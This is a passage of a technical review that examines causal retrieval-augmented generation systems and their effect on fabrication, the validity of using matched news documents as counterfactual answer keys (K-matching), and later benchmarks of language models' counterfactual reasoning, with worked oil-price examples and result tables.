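|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9 | 59.3 | 46.7 |
| Similar in meaning | 24.9 | 59.4 | 47.1 |
| Causal | 31.6 | 61.0 | 58.3 |
| Causal, plus 25% random | 27.9 | 60.4 | 52.7 |
| Causal, with 25% removed | 28.6 | 57.3 | 54.2 |

This is decent evidence that the links a model judges to be causal are more useful than other links. It also suggests that bad links do harm, because relevancy with random links was slightly lower than the 48.8 the same model scored on this subject with no documents. In a separate test, adding the gates lowered F1 and relevancy unless a model then filtered out the retrieved material it considered non-causal. That filter isn't always stable. Across three runs on the same questions, its selections overlapped by an average of only 53% with a small Llama model, compared with 85% and 96% for two other models.

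But none of the three scores measures fabrication. Wang and colleagues reported a score for support in the first CausalRAG paper but not in this one. Two experts checked 200 of the gates and accepted 191 as valid causal relationships. That suggests the model's causal judgement is good, but an expert can accept a link that no document in the collection mentions.

### Results from later tests

Every system here outperformed the alternatives in the paper that introduced it. The less favorable results come from later papers that used one of these systems as a comparison.

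CausalRAG is the clearest case. When Khatibi and colleagues ran it with GPT-4, 17% to 21% of its answers were flagged, a higher share on every benchmark than for three retrieval methods without a causal graph. The only method that did worse, at 20% to 25%, was also based on causal graphs. On AdversarialQA, CausalRAG's rate was 18%, the same as for plain retrieval in the table of components.

*CausalRAG2* also reports a rerun of the original CausalRAG. CausalRAG had lower relevancy than LightRAG on each of five standard question-answering benchmarks, scoring 17.4 against 50.5 on Natural Questions. But on questions about academic papers, the kind of material in its original tests, it beat LightRAG in all five subjects and plain retrieval in four, although its lead over plain retrieval was at most 2.5 points.

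Researchers have little reason to tune a rival's system carefully, so some of this may be due to poor settings. That explanation is less convincing for the second rerun, because the two CausalRAG papers have the same first author. Bansal and Agarwal, whose survey covers work up to March 2026, give "medium" confidence to the claim that causal retrieval makes answers better supported, and describe the evidence as promising but limited in scale. They also warn that published studies probably over-represent positive results. Even "medium" seems too high given the two reruns.

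### A causal graph without sources

If drawing a causal graph helps a model reason, some of the benefit might not require documents. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, tested this with a training method called CDCR-SFT. A model learns to read a question, write out a causal graph, reason along the graph and then answer. The 25,368 training examples are based on questions from the CLadder benchmark, and the method never uses an outside source.

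After this training, Llama 3.1-8B scored 95.33% on unseen CLadder questions, compared with 72.88% for the best prompting method and 94.8% reported for people. The paper also reports a 10% improvement on HaluEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell fabricated content from sound content in dialogues, answers and summaries.

The HaluEval result is weaker than the 10% figure suggests. The trained model got 54.93% right, 3.2 points more than the best prompting method (51.73%), and the 10% seems to come from a comparison with a weaker alternative. HaluEval pairs each fabricated sample with a sound one, so guessing would probably score about 50%, and another of the four models that Li and colleagues trained scored 48.53%. The benchmark also tests whether a model can spot fabrication in text it didn't write, which is a different skill from not fabricating.

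Li and colleagues also trained a version on the questions and answers alone, without graphs or reasoning. For Llama, it scored 87.25% on CLadder and 44.97% on HaluEval, so the graphs and reasoning together added 8 and 10 points. Because both were removed at once, we can't tell whether the graphs matter or whether any written reasoning would have done as well. The random forest that Clarke and colleagues trained on superficial features also scored almost exactly 87.25%, so much of the improvement may come from learning the benchmark's patterns. On WIQA, a benchmark of "what if" questions not used in training, the gain over the best prompting method was 3.3 points, or 7 questions out of 212.

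A model can probably learn to reason better with causal graphs and no sources, at least when the question fully describes the situation. There is very little evidence that this makes it fabricate less.

### Structure or sources

For systems that do use documents, the results in *CausalRAG2* let us roughly separate the two. The model's average scores across the five academic subjects were as follows.

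| Condition | F1 | Relevancy |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 17.0 | 47.1 |
| Plain retrieval | 33.8 | 59.6 |
| CausalRAG2 | 39.8 | 62.3 |

Plain retrieval accounts for 74% of the total gain in F1 and 83% of the gain in relevancy. LeanRAG, which uses a layered graph that isn't causal, averaged 37.9 on F1, so the causal part may add only about 2 points.

The five standard benchmarks gave the opposite result. Plain retrieval raised the average F1 only from 7.7 to 8.3, while CausalRAG2 reached 39.6. But something seems wrong with the plain retrieval baseline. On HotpotQA, it scored less than half as much as the model with no documents. On Natural Questions, it got an F1 of 7.6, although Bansal and Agarwal's survey lists a plain retrieval system from 2020 whose answers exactly matched the reference 44.5% of the time. Perhaps the baseline wrote long answers to questions that needed two words.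 A baseline this weak exaggerates the value of structure.

The table below compares all seven studies. None measured fabricated causal links specifically. The medical study and the CausalRAG and CDF-RAG papers came closest. In the medical study, people looked for fabrications of any kind. In the other two, a language model judged whole answers or all their statements together.

| Study | Test | Measure and judge | Main result | Effect of the causal part |
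|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, CausalRAG | Academic papers, five questions each | Support for all statements (model) | 78.0, against 67.4 for HippoRAG2 | Not tested |
| Khatibi and colleagues, CDF-RAG | About 2,200 benchmark questions | Answers flagged as hallucinated (model) | 4–7%, against 11–14% for the best alternative | 14% to 12% |
| Parekh and colleagues, CC-RAG | 43 questions, 40 documents | Similarity and style (formulas), preference (people and models) | People preferred it on 23 questions and plain retrieval on 11 | Not tested |
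| Wang and colleagues, CausalRAG2 | Five standard benchmarks and five academic subjects | Word overlap (formula), recall and relevancy (model) | F1 of 39.8 on academic papers, against 33.8 for plain retrieval | F1 of 31.6, against 23.9 with random links |
| Sng and colleagues, retrieval and debate | 18 causal links, six models | Contradictory ratings (the researchers) | 50% alone, 13.9% with retrieval, 12.5% with debate | Not tested |
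| Ngo and Rahgozar, medical agent | 10 questions, 234 abstracts | Accuracy and fabrications of any kind (people) | No fabrications, against one without documents | Accuracy of 95, against 94 for LightRAG |
| Li and colleagues, CDCR-SFT | CLadder, WIQA and HaluEval | Correct answers (answer key) | 54.9% on HaluEval, against 51.7% for the best prompting method | 45.0% without graphs and reasoning |

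All of these tests used models well behind the current frontier. This affects the measured rates more than the comparisons between methods, but the comparisons could change too, because a model that already uses evidence accurately may gain less from having it arranged.

Gendron and colleagues' own tests of Causal Cartographer don't fill this gap, because they score predicted values and not the causal claims in an answer. Wang and colleagues' test with random links could be adapted to fill it. A researcher would keep the causal graph fixed and change only the passages attached to the arrows. The passages would stay in place for one set of answers, be removed for a second and be shuffled between arrows for a third. If the fabrication rate were the same in all three sets, the passages would be helping readers check answers but not reducing fabrication.

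## Using a second recorded situation as the counterfactual

The proposal's fourth premise is that recorded values can stand in for counterfactual outcomes. Without a stand-in, we can't score a "what if" answer against real-world data. In Causal Cartographer, Gendron and colleagues look for a second document that describes nearly the same situation with the event in question changed, and treat the outcome it records as the right answer.

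### The fundamental problem of causal inference

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the obstacle its name. Suppose that a unit u, such as a child, a plot of land or one week in the oil market, could receive either a treatment t or an alternative c. The unit then has two potential outcomes, Y(u, t) and Y(u, c), and the effect of the treatment on it is

Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

Only one of the two outcomes happens, so nobody can observe the difference between them. One of Holland's examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. The child takes a test at the end, and we will never know what the same child would have scored after the other programme.

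Even someone who flicks a light switch sees the room dark and lit at two different moments, and has to assume that nothing else changed in between. If the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, they would be much less sure what the switch did.

Holland describes two general ways around the problem. The statistical solution gives up on the individual case and estimates the average effect over many units. The scientific solution assumes that two units are alike, so that each shows what would have happened to the other. Holland calls this assumption unit homogeneity:

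Y(u₁, t) = Y(u₂, t) and Y(u₁, c) = Y(u₂, c)

Using a second situation as the counterfactual assumes that the two units would have the same outcome if both were treated and the same outcome if neither were. A laboratory scientist can make this assumption plausible by preparing two samples until they look identical in every relevant way. Nobody can confirm it, though, because when only one unit is treated, each comparison involves an outcome that never occurred.

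Even a randomised trial generally can't settle an individual case, as *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) points out. Suppose half of the patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prevent recovery in everyone who would have recovered without it. Both possibilities fit the trial results, but they give opposite answers about whether the drug changes a given patient's outcome. According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), an untestable counterfactual assumption rests on an arbitrary choice, and the paper proposes models in which analysts at least state that choice openly.

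### Causal blankets and K-matching

Causal Cartographer uses the scientific solution, with the causal graph deciding which similarities matter. The method needs two definitions.

A causal blanket of a target variable T is a set of T's ancestors whose values fully determine T's value. An ancestor of T is any variable from which a path of arrows leads to T.

A second document K-matches a first if, after an intervention on K variables in the first document's situation, the blanket has the same values in both. The second document then serves as the first one's counterfactual.

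Here is an invented example, with the graph lockdown → demand → price ← production cut.

| Variable | Document 1 | Document 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Demand for oil | Low | Low |
| Production cut | No | Yes |
| Price of crude oil | 25 dollars | 42 dollars |

If demand and production cuts fully determine the price, they form a blanket. The blanket can leave out the lockdown, which affects the price only through demand. The documents differ in one blanket variable, so K is 1. The test question is what the price in document 1 would have been if producers had cut output, and the reference answer is 42 dollars. If a system predicts 40 dollars, its error is |40 − 42| / 42, or 4.8%.

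The idea resembles the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill described in 1843. In a passage Holland quotes, Mill compares two instances that "have every circumstance in common save one". No two weeks in the oil market are that similar. K-matching requires less, because the documents only have to agree on the blanket, and they may differ on K of its variables if the question changes those variables. This makes K-matching much easier to use, but its validity depends on having the right blanket.

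### The theorem and its proof

Let X be the K variables that the question changes and x′ their new values. Let B be the blanket and b its values in document 2. The theorem states that if document 2 K-matches document 1, then

P(T after do(X = x′) | everything recorded in document 1) = P(T | B = b)

The left side is a counterfactual and the right side is only an association, so by Pearl's rule, the argument from one to the other must rely on assumptions. For the two oil documents, the proof goes roughly as follows.

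1. Write down the question. It asks for the price after a cut, given a lockdown, low demand, no cut and a recorded price of 25.
2. Keep demand where it was. The lockdown stays in force in the imagined version of events, and demand was low because of the lockdown, so demand is still low.
3. Drop the other facts. Low demand and a cut determine the price between them, so the lockdown and the recorded 25 dollars have nothing to add. This leaves P(price | do(cut), low demand).
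4. Replace doing with seeing. The second rule of Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for simplifying expressions that contain do( ), allows this if no back-door path connects the cut with the price. The result is P(price | cut, low demand), which is the right side of the theorem.
5. Read off the answer. If the blanket leaves no room for chance, every document with low demand and a cut has the same price, and document 2 gives it as 42.

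A back-door path starts with an arrow into the variable that the question changes and ends at the target. The airline example has one, restrictions ← outbreak → revenue. Suppose a government restricted travel in every severe week and in no mild one, and that luck didn't affect revenue. Revenue would then always be 40 with restrictions and 100 without them. Restrictions are an ancestor of revenue and would predict it perfectly, but they aren't a complete blanket. Lifting them in a severe week would bring revenue to 80, not 100, because the outbreak would still keep people at home. A blanket has to determine the target even when somebody intervenes, and perfect prediction in the records doesn't guarantee this.

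On their project page, Gendron and colleagues describe the method as "provably estimating real-world counterfactuals", but they proved only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. In their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they describe it more modestly and more accurately, writing only that they obtained the counterfactuals by matching data from diverse news sources.

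### When the blanket is incomplete

Suppose the world's storage tanks were full in document 1's week and had plenty of room in document 2's, and neither article mentions this. Full tanks push the price down because buyers have nowhere to put more oil. With made-up numbers, the price in a week of low demand could be

price = 31 + 11C − 6F

where C is 1 if producers cut output and F is 1 if the tanks are full. The rule gives the recorded prices, 31 − 6 = 25 for document 1 and 31 + 11 = 42 for document 2. A cut wouldn't have emptied the tanks overnight, so document 1's price with a cut would have been 31 + 11 − 6 = 36.

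The reference of 42 is therefore 6 dollars too high. Using it attributes the whole 17-dollar difference between the documents to the cut, which accounts for only 11 dollars. The prediction of 40 scores an error of 4.8% against this reference, but its true error is 11%. A system that correctly answered 36 would score much worse, with an error of 14%.

If the tanks had instead been full in document 2's week, the rule could be 25 + 23C − 6F, which also gives 25 and 42, and the right answer would be 48. If storage never mattered, the right answer would be 42. All three rules fit both documents exactly. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as the central theoretical obstacle to counterfactual reasoning, since models that explain the observed facts equally well can still give completely different answers about what would have happened otherwise.

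We could record storage and add it to the blanket, but oil prices also depend on exchange rates, wars, the weather and what traders expect next month, and each variable we add makes a match harder to find. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), a statistics paper concerning deaths from severe sepsis, notes that comparable treated and untreated patients become hard to find with even a moderate number of variables.

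A rough calculation shows how quickly matches become rare as the blanket grows. CausalWorld comes from 500 news events. Suppose each event had its own document, every document recorded every variable, and each variable were like a coin flip. For any particular change, a document would have an average of about 62 partners with a blanket of three variables and 0.5 with a blanket of ten. With twenty, only about one document in 2,100 would have a partner. Real documents leave out many variables, and 63% of CausalWorld's variables appear in only one document, so they have nothing to match. Matches will therefore tend to come from small blankets, which are the least likely to be complete.

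### When chance plays a part

The proof also requires the blanket to determine the target without chance. In *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2024) argues that this is unrealistic, using the example of a patient who goes untreated and doesn't recover. In a standard structural causal model, the unobserved factors must determine whether treatment would have cured her. In Beckers's alternative, a rule can allow several values for the same causes, so recovery and continued illness both remain possible. The statisticians Dawid and Senn, whom Beckers quotes, go further and doubt that a unique counterfactual outcome exists unless the whole universe is deterministic.

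Their doubt is philosophical, but chance also has a practical effect on the scores. Suppose that prices in weeks with low demand and a cut are normally distributed, with a mean of 42 dollars and a standard deviation of 4. The price recorded in Document 2 is then one draw from that distribution. Even a system that predicted the mean exactly would miss a single recorded price by about 3.2 dollars on average, which is 7.6% of 42. An error of 4.8% would therefore not be evidence that the system was wrong.

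Determinism also helps justify using observations in place of interventions in the proof. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) show that hidden common causes can't distort the data if the recorded history and the action fully determine each outcome. They consider this assumption reasonable for some low-level physics and engineering, but hidden common causes are the norm in typical datasets. News reports about oil are surely closer to typical datasets than to data from physics experiments.

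Comparing documents that agree on the whole blanket is an easy check. If the blanket is complete and chance plays no part, they must all record the same target value. Suppose three articles all report low demand and no cut, but give prices of 25, 29 and 33 dollars. Then something is missing from the blanket, chance matters, or the articles use words differently. We also shouldn't expect counterfactual predictions to be more precise than this spread.

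### The recorded outcome that the test ignores

Step 3 of the proof ignores the 25 dollars that document 1 recorded. This is harmless if the blanket is complete, since there is then no unobserved factor left to infer. Otherwise it discards useful evidence. In the airline example, the week's recorded revenue raised the answer from 80 to 87. In the oil example, an unusually low price is a clue that the tanks were full, and a system that used this clue to answer 36 would score lower for it.

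Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, found the same confusion in models that generate video for self-driving cars. In one case, a car approaches an intersection and a red car then comes out of a side street. The question is what the camera would have filmed if the first car had accelerated. Developers usually give the model the footage from before the change and the new path, and take its output as the counterfactual. But the early footage doesn't reveal that a red car is coming, so the model may produce a perfectly realistic video without one. Zhang and colleagues write the two quantities as

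p(Y under a′ | H, F⁺) and p(Y | H, a′)

where H is the shared footage, a′ the alternative action and F⁺ the footage of what really happened next. Only the first is a counterfactual about that drive. The theorem's P(T | B = b) has the same form as the second, with the blanket in place of the early footage and the new path.

Real driving can't supply the reference video either, so the researchers used a simulator to run the same scene again with the other action. Neither model they tested matched the rerun. When they carried evidence from the actual footage into the new camera view, the results improved substantially without retraining. This is decent evidence that ignoring the recorded outcome reduces accuracy, though the clips were short and the other road users didn't react to the changed driving. A simulator avoids the matching problem because it holds fixed even the factors nobody wrote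 down. But the test is then no longer about the real world, which was the reason for using news articles.

### When the rest of the situation doesn't hold still

Step 2 kept demand low because the lockdown was still in force. In general, the facts that the question leaves unchanged have to determine the values of the shared variables. This fails if the change itself affects those variables. Suppose news of a production cut makes refiners stockpile oil, so that demand in document 1 would have recovered and added 5 dollars to the price. The right answer would then be 47.

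In that case, Document 2 instead shows what a cut does while something else holds demand down. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) gives the standard name for this kind of effect, the controlled direct effect, which is the average effect of changing one variable with an intermediate variable fixed at a chosen value. This effect can be worth knowing, but a reader who asks what would have happened with a cut usually wants the stockpiling included.

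### When two documents use the same word

Matching also assumes that "low demand" means the same thing in both articles. One reporter might use it for a 15% fall and another for a 25% fall. If each additional percentage point lowers the price by a dollar, and the deeper fall was in document 1, the reference should be 32 dollars, not 42. A "production cut" could also be a token cut by one country or a deal between all the major exporters, and the two prices might be for different grades of crude.

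CausalWorld is especially prone to this because it merges reports from different countries and dates. Replacing words with exact figures would make the meaning clearer, but two documents almost never report the same figure. Stricter definitions leave fewer matches, as larger blankets do.

### When the graph is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the causal graph is right. Gendron and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the method must treat the full graph as known, so using the test to validate that graph would be circular.

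Suppose the extraction agent missed the arrow from storage to price. The blanket then contains only demand and cuts, so the matching procedure ignores storage and the reference comes out as 42. A system that reasons with the same incomplete graph will also ignore storage and probably answer near 42. It passes because the same omission shaped both its answer and the reference, while a system with the correct graph would answer 36 and fail.

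The circularity matters less if the aim is only to compare how well two language models compute with a given graph, since both are scored against the same key. Testing the graph itself would require choosing the matches with a graph from another source. Experts could help to supply one. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) proposes a method for choosing which questions to ask them and in what order. If experts drew the graph of oil prices and the extraction agent never saw it, a good score would at least not come from a shared mistake.

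### What a match shows

By the theorem, the test reduces to predicting an outcome from its causes. A system that answers 42 has shown that it can estimate what oil costs when demand is low and producers have cut output. It could do this without having learned that the cut raised the price.

For example, suppose that cuts have no effect on the price, and that producers only announce them when they already expect a recovery. Cuts and high prices would still appear together, and document 2 would still record 42 dollars. A system that relied on this pattern would answer 42 and get a perfect score, but with a cut, the price in document 1 would still have been 25. A match is therefore consistent with both a graph with an arrow from cuts to prices and one where expectations drive both. A model could also match because it had memorized the price from its training text.

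Checking for a match has some value because it rules out systems that can't predict the outcome even when given its main causes. Cornish and colleagues use this kind of elimination as the basis of a method for testing digital twins, which are simulations of a real process such as a patient's physiology. Observational records can show that a twin is wrong, but Cornish and colleagues prove that without further assumptions even an infinitely large set of records can't certify that a twin responds correctly to interventions.

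Their tests use worst-case bounds that go back to the economist Charles Manski. Suppose the price of oil always lies between 10 and 80 dollars, and producers cut output in 30 of 100 weeks, with an average price of 42 in those weeks. What would the average have been if they had cut output in every week? The other 70 weeks could have averaged anything from 10 to 80, so the answer lies between

0.3 × 42 + 0.7 × 10 = 19.6 and 0.3 × 42 + 0.7 × 80 = 68.6

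A system that predicts an average of 75 is wrong no matter what the articles left out, but 25, 50 and 65 are all possible. The range is wide because the calculation makes no assumption about why producers cut output when they did. K-matching produces a single number from the same kind of records, and its extra precision comes entirely from its assumptions.

### What a miss shows

Suppose a system answers 30 against the reference of 42. The fault could be in at least four places.

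| Possible fault | In the oil example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction | The system has the right graph but underestimates what a cut does | Give it the causes in document 2 and ask for the price directly, without any "what if" |
| The graph | Storage is missing from the blanket | Compare the prices in several documents that agree on the whole blanket |
| The record | The article misprinted the price | Look up the price in market data |
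| The match | "Low demand" means different things in the two articles | Read both articles |

The first check is useful because the theorem makes the two questions equivalent. If a system gets document 2's price right when asked directly but answers 30 when asked about document 1, either it handles counterfactuals badly or it has used something in document 1 that the blanket leaves out. Only its written reasoning might show which happened. A low score on such a test is therefore a reason to investigate before concluding that the system's causal reasoning is bad.

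### Matching in statistics

Statisticians have matched cases for decades, and *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010) defines matching as any method that tries to make the background variables similarly distributed in the treated and untreated groups. This definition is about groups, and when each group has many units, differences that nobody recorded can cancel out.

Under the first storage rule, 31 + 11C − 6F, the true effect of a cut is 11 dollars. Suppose an analyst compares a week that had a cut with one that didn't. The difference is 17 if only the week without the cut had full tanks, 5 if only the week with the cut did, and 11 otherwise. A single pair of documents could give any of these three values. But if the tanks are full half of the time regardless of what producers do, the average over many pairs is 11, even though no article mentions storage.

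More observations don't help if the unrecorded factor is related to the treatment. Suppose producers tend to cut output when the tanks are full, so that the tanks are full in 80% of weeks with a cut and 20% of the others. The average price is then $37.20 in weeks with a cut and $29.80 in the others, and the apparent effect is $7.40 however many weeks the analyst collects.

With many units, the analyst can also run checks that aren't possible with two documents. The analyst can see whether the two groups overlap, meaning that weeks with and without a cut both occur at each level of demand, and can drop the weeks that have no counterpart. Holland also suggests estimating the effect separately in different subgroups. If a cut is worth 5 dollars in summer and 20 in winter, the analyst can learn little about any particular week from the average of all of them.

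Researchers who compare small numbers of cases have had to defend much stronger assumptions. Lieberson argues in *Small N's and big conclusions* that applying Mill's methods to a few countries or revolutions requires a deterministic world, no measurement errors, a single cause and no interactions between causes. K-matching doesn't need the last two assumptions, because a blanket can contain several causes, and they can interact since the whole combination has to match. But it still needs determinism and accurate records. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, recommends comparing conditional probabilities. Here that would mean comparing how often the price exceeds 40 dollars with a cut and without one, which takes more than two documents.

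Statistical matching is more reliable, but for an easier question. It estimates an average effect, whereas the question about document 1 concerns a single week. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) makes the same point about matching and related methods, which replace the missing outcome with assumptions and never produce the counterfactual itself.

Statisticians have at least been able to compare such estimates with experiments. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether the non-experimental methods of the time could reproduce the results of a randomised trial of a job-training programme. In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2024) review the nearly four decades of research since and conclude that these methods can sometimes match experimental results. They consider overlap critical, partly because good overlap makes the results depend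 less on which method the analyst picks.

Researchers could test K-matching in a similar way in a field that has both news reports and experiments, such as shop prices. They would match reports of price rises with reports of otherwise similar shops that kept their prices steady, average the differences in sales, and compare the result with what happened when a retailer changed prices at random. Agreement would support using K-matching to estimate average effects in that field. It wouldn't confirm the estimate for any individual shop, because the experiment can't show what that shop would have sold at a different price either.

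## What tests against recorded outcomes have found

Researchers have scored models' answers to "what if" questions against references ranging from the models' own opinions to randomised trials. A good score is only as reliable as the reference used, and the earliest tests of the proposal used the weakest references.

### Made-up worlds and self-ratings

*Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (October 2024) tested its method in two ways. The first test used counterfactual questions from CLadder. Each question describes a made-up world of three or four variables, so the right answer follows from the description.

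In one example, a person earns a high salary if they drink coffee or if a certain background factor is active. The factor is inactive, but the person would still earn a high salary if they drank coffee, because coffee alone is enough. GPT-4o drew the correct graph but read the "or" as an "and" and answered no, reasoning that the inactive factor suggested "a lack of additional income influence".

The researchers ran the method twice, once with graphs that the model built itself and once with the true graphs.

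| Model | Own graph | True graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.26% | 60.53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.86% | 56.58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.31% | 49.80% |
| Llama 3.1 | 52.11% (about 65% of the questions) | 58.05% |

Guessing would score about 50%. Giving GPT-4o the true graph raised its score by 8 points, but it still got nearly 40% of the questions wrong, so the main bottleneck was prediction, working out a variable's value from its causes. This was clearest with GPT-3.5, which scored at about chance even when given the true graphs, although its own graphs needed an average of only 0.58 changes to match them, the fewest of any model.

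The method itself may have lowered accuracy somewhat, because each step gives the model only a variable's direct causes and not the full question. An early version of GPT-4 scored 59.77% with a plain prompt and 62.31% with CausalCoT, a prompt that asks for a step-by-step causal derivation. No version of the method reached 62.31%, even with the true graph. The small model that Li and colleagues trained on CLadder-style questions has since surpassed all of these scores, with 95% on the benchmark.

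The second test used real news. The researchers collected 5,486 news events about oil prices but used only a few documents that they could check by hand. Because they had no correct answers to compare the counterfactuals with, they asked the models to rate the plausibility of their own output from 0 to 1. For an article on Malaysia's economy, GPT-4o gave its graphs of the reported events an average of 0.85 and its counterfactuals 0.74. Llama 3.1 gave its graphs 0.56 and its counterfactuals 0.26.

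Each model rated its own counterfactuals, so GPT-4o's may have been better than Llama's, or GPT-4o may just have been a more generous judge. The models also rated themselves on the CLadder questions, which have an answer key. Llama gave its counterfactual graphs 0.76 and GPT-4o gave its own 0.49, although both models got about 52% of the answers right. The researchers noticed that more accurate models tended to rate themselves lower, but when the models used their own graphs, their accuracies differed by less than 2 points, which is too little to establish a trend.

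### Answers recorded in the news

In Causal Cartographer, Gendron and colleagues replaced the self-ratings with recorded values. They drew 400 questions of two kinds from the CausalWorld graph. An observation question gives the values of a variable's causes in one document and asks for the variable's value in the same document. A counterfactual question changes the value of one cause and takes its answer from a matching document, so it depends on the assumptions described in the previous section.

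The reasoning agent follows the three steps from the airline example, one variable at a time. At each step, it gives the model only the variable's direct causes, or its direct effects when reasoning backwards. In the earlier oil example, the agent would work out demand from the lockdown, impose the production cut, and then predict the price from demand and the cut alone. If the article also mentioned that an oil minister had resigned, the agent would not pass that detail to the model. The baseline was again CausalCoT, which handles the whole problem in one prompt.

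The tests compared the agent with CausalCoT, using o3-mini, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1-8B. The agent did slightly better on questions that asked for a true/false answer or a trend (rising, falling or stable). On numerical questions, the two had similar errors with GPT-4.1. With o3-mini, the agent had much lower errors on counterfactual questions, but CausalCoT did better on observation questions.

It's unclear why o3-mini's results differed between the two kinds of question. One possibility is that a counterfactual question puts facts about two situations into the CausalCoT prompt, and o3-mini mixed them up. An observation question has only one set of facts, so hiding most of them from the model helps less.

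The numerical comparison also leaves out some failures. Gendron and colleagues excluded about 4% of the answers as nonsensical numbers, and they could calculate an error only for numerical answers, but models often gave a trend instead. If the recorded price is $42, an answer of "higher" is left out, while an answer of $30 is scored as a 29% error, even though it may be more useful. The agent and the baseline may therefore have been scored on different sets of questions.

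The efficiency gains are clearer. With Llama, the agent cut the text that the model had to read by 72% and the text it wrote by 91%. The agent calls the model more often but needs far fewer retries. These percentages compare the agent with CausalCoT, which timed out on most of its Llama runs. Still, the agent is an improvement because it lets a small model finish the task.

These figures all measure prediction and cost, not how often the graph or the answers contain fabricated relations. The appendices add confusion matrices and scores for similar wording, but they don't count fabricated relations either. The agent's design could make a fabricated relation more harmful. If the graph wrongly lists the minister's resignation as a cause of the oil price, the agent has to use it, whereas a model with the full article might notice that the article doesn't connect the two.

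Two simple baselines would make the results easier to interpret. One would repeat the first document's value as the answer, to show how much the change mattered. The other would give the model only the second document's date and ask for the value, to test for memorization. The news is from 2020, before any of the three models was trained, so they may have seen some of the answers in training.

### Newer models and harder questions

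The coffee question stated that the background factor was inactive, so the model could skip the first of the three steps in the airline example, which was to infer the unobserved factor. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Executable Counterfactuals* that many tests have this flaw. A question that gives the value of every background factor is about an intervention, even if it is worded as a counterfactual.

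One test uses short computer programs with a hidden input. One program takes a number x and a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. If x is above 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5 and x × r otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. If the program returned 19 for x = 16, what would it have returned for x = 10 with the same r?

1. Infer the hidden value. No whole number times 16 is 19, so the program must have added, and r is 3.
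2. Intervene by setting x to 10.
3. Predict. The program would have returned 3 − 10 = −7.

The intervention version of the question states that r is 3. In some programs, several hidden values fit what happened, and the model has to give every possible answer to get full marks. Hiding the value reduced the accuracy of models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 by 25% to 40%. The table shows the share of counterfactual questions that three models got fully right.

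| Model | Simple branches | Longer branches | Several hidden values | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 41.7% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 74.4% |

When models failed, they often assumed an arbitrary hidden value, tried every value in turn, or lost track while working through unnecessary cases. Larger models didn't necessarily plan better. In a family of open models, larger versions calculated more accurately, but o4-mini, acting as a judge, rated the 7-billion-parameter version's planning above the 32-billion version's on three of the four tasks.

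Training helped more. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 13.9% to 67.8% on simple branches and from 3.3% to 8.1% on loops, which weren't in its training. Imitating a stronger model's reasoning raised the score on simple branches to 59.0% but lowered the score on loops to 2.1%.

The 2024 study traced failures to prediction, while Vashishtha and colleagues traced them to inferring hidden values. The findings are compatible because CLadder's questions supplied those values, which real news doesn't do. Causal Cartographer's test wouldn't reveal much about the ability to infer hidden values either, because it doesn't use the first document's recorded outcome.

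By August 2026, leading models could write long, fluent answers to much broader questions. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, tested six of them on 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.11, and the other four scored between 52 and 56.

GPT-5.4 scores each answer on two parts, which are averaged. For the first, it breaks the answer into causal links and calculates the share that are clearly expressed. For example, an answer might include the claim that people without smartphones would have bought more cameras, which would have kept photo shops open. These links earn credit if they are stated clearly, whether or not they would have held. The second part gives marks for qualities such as keeping to the premise, covering the important mechanisms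 and admitting uncertainty. The score therefore mostly measures whether an answer is coherent and complete, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of real-world causal truth.

The scores seem to be a reasonably reliable measure of coherence. Replacing the judge with Claude Sonnet 5 left the ranking of the six models unchanged. The scores had a correlation of 0.83 with people's scores, compared with 0.94 between people. Of GPT-5.5's weaker answers, 49% had a gap in the causal chain and 15% drifted from the premise.

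The same six models scored between 77% and 86% on CounterBench, where earlier leading models had scored at about chance. The difference could come from the models, the prompts or the choice of questions. Even the higher scores aren't strong evidence of causal reasoning, because the simple random forest mentioned earlier scored 79.1%.

Writing a good counterfactual is a separate skill, and models may be worse at it. *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026) tested whether six models could change a clinical case just enough to change the right answer. Of 900 attempts, 228 (25.3%) were valid. In 57% of the failures the right answer stayed the same, and in 26% the model changed too much. MedGemma, a specialised medical model, succeeded about 65% of the time, so the other five averaged about 17%.

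### Published findings as the answer key

A test's answer key is much more reliable when it comes from studies designed to separate causes from correlations. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) collects 40 policy findings from peer-reviewed research, based on randomised trials or on methods that economists use when they can't run one. In one case, Israeli daycare centres began to fine parents who picked up their children late, and lateness rose because parents treated the fine as a price. A model had to answer what would have happened without the fine, and the correct answer is that lateness would have been lower.

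Four models answered each question ten times with each of five prompts, for 8,000 answers. For 26 of the findings, the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. The study also classified each finding by how well it fits common expectations.

| Type of finding | Cases | Average accuracy | Gain from step-by-step reasoning |
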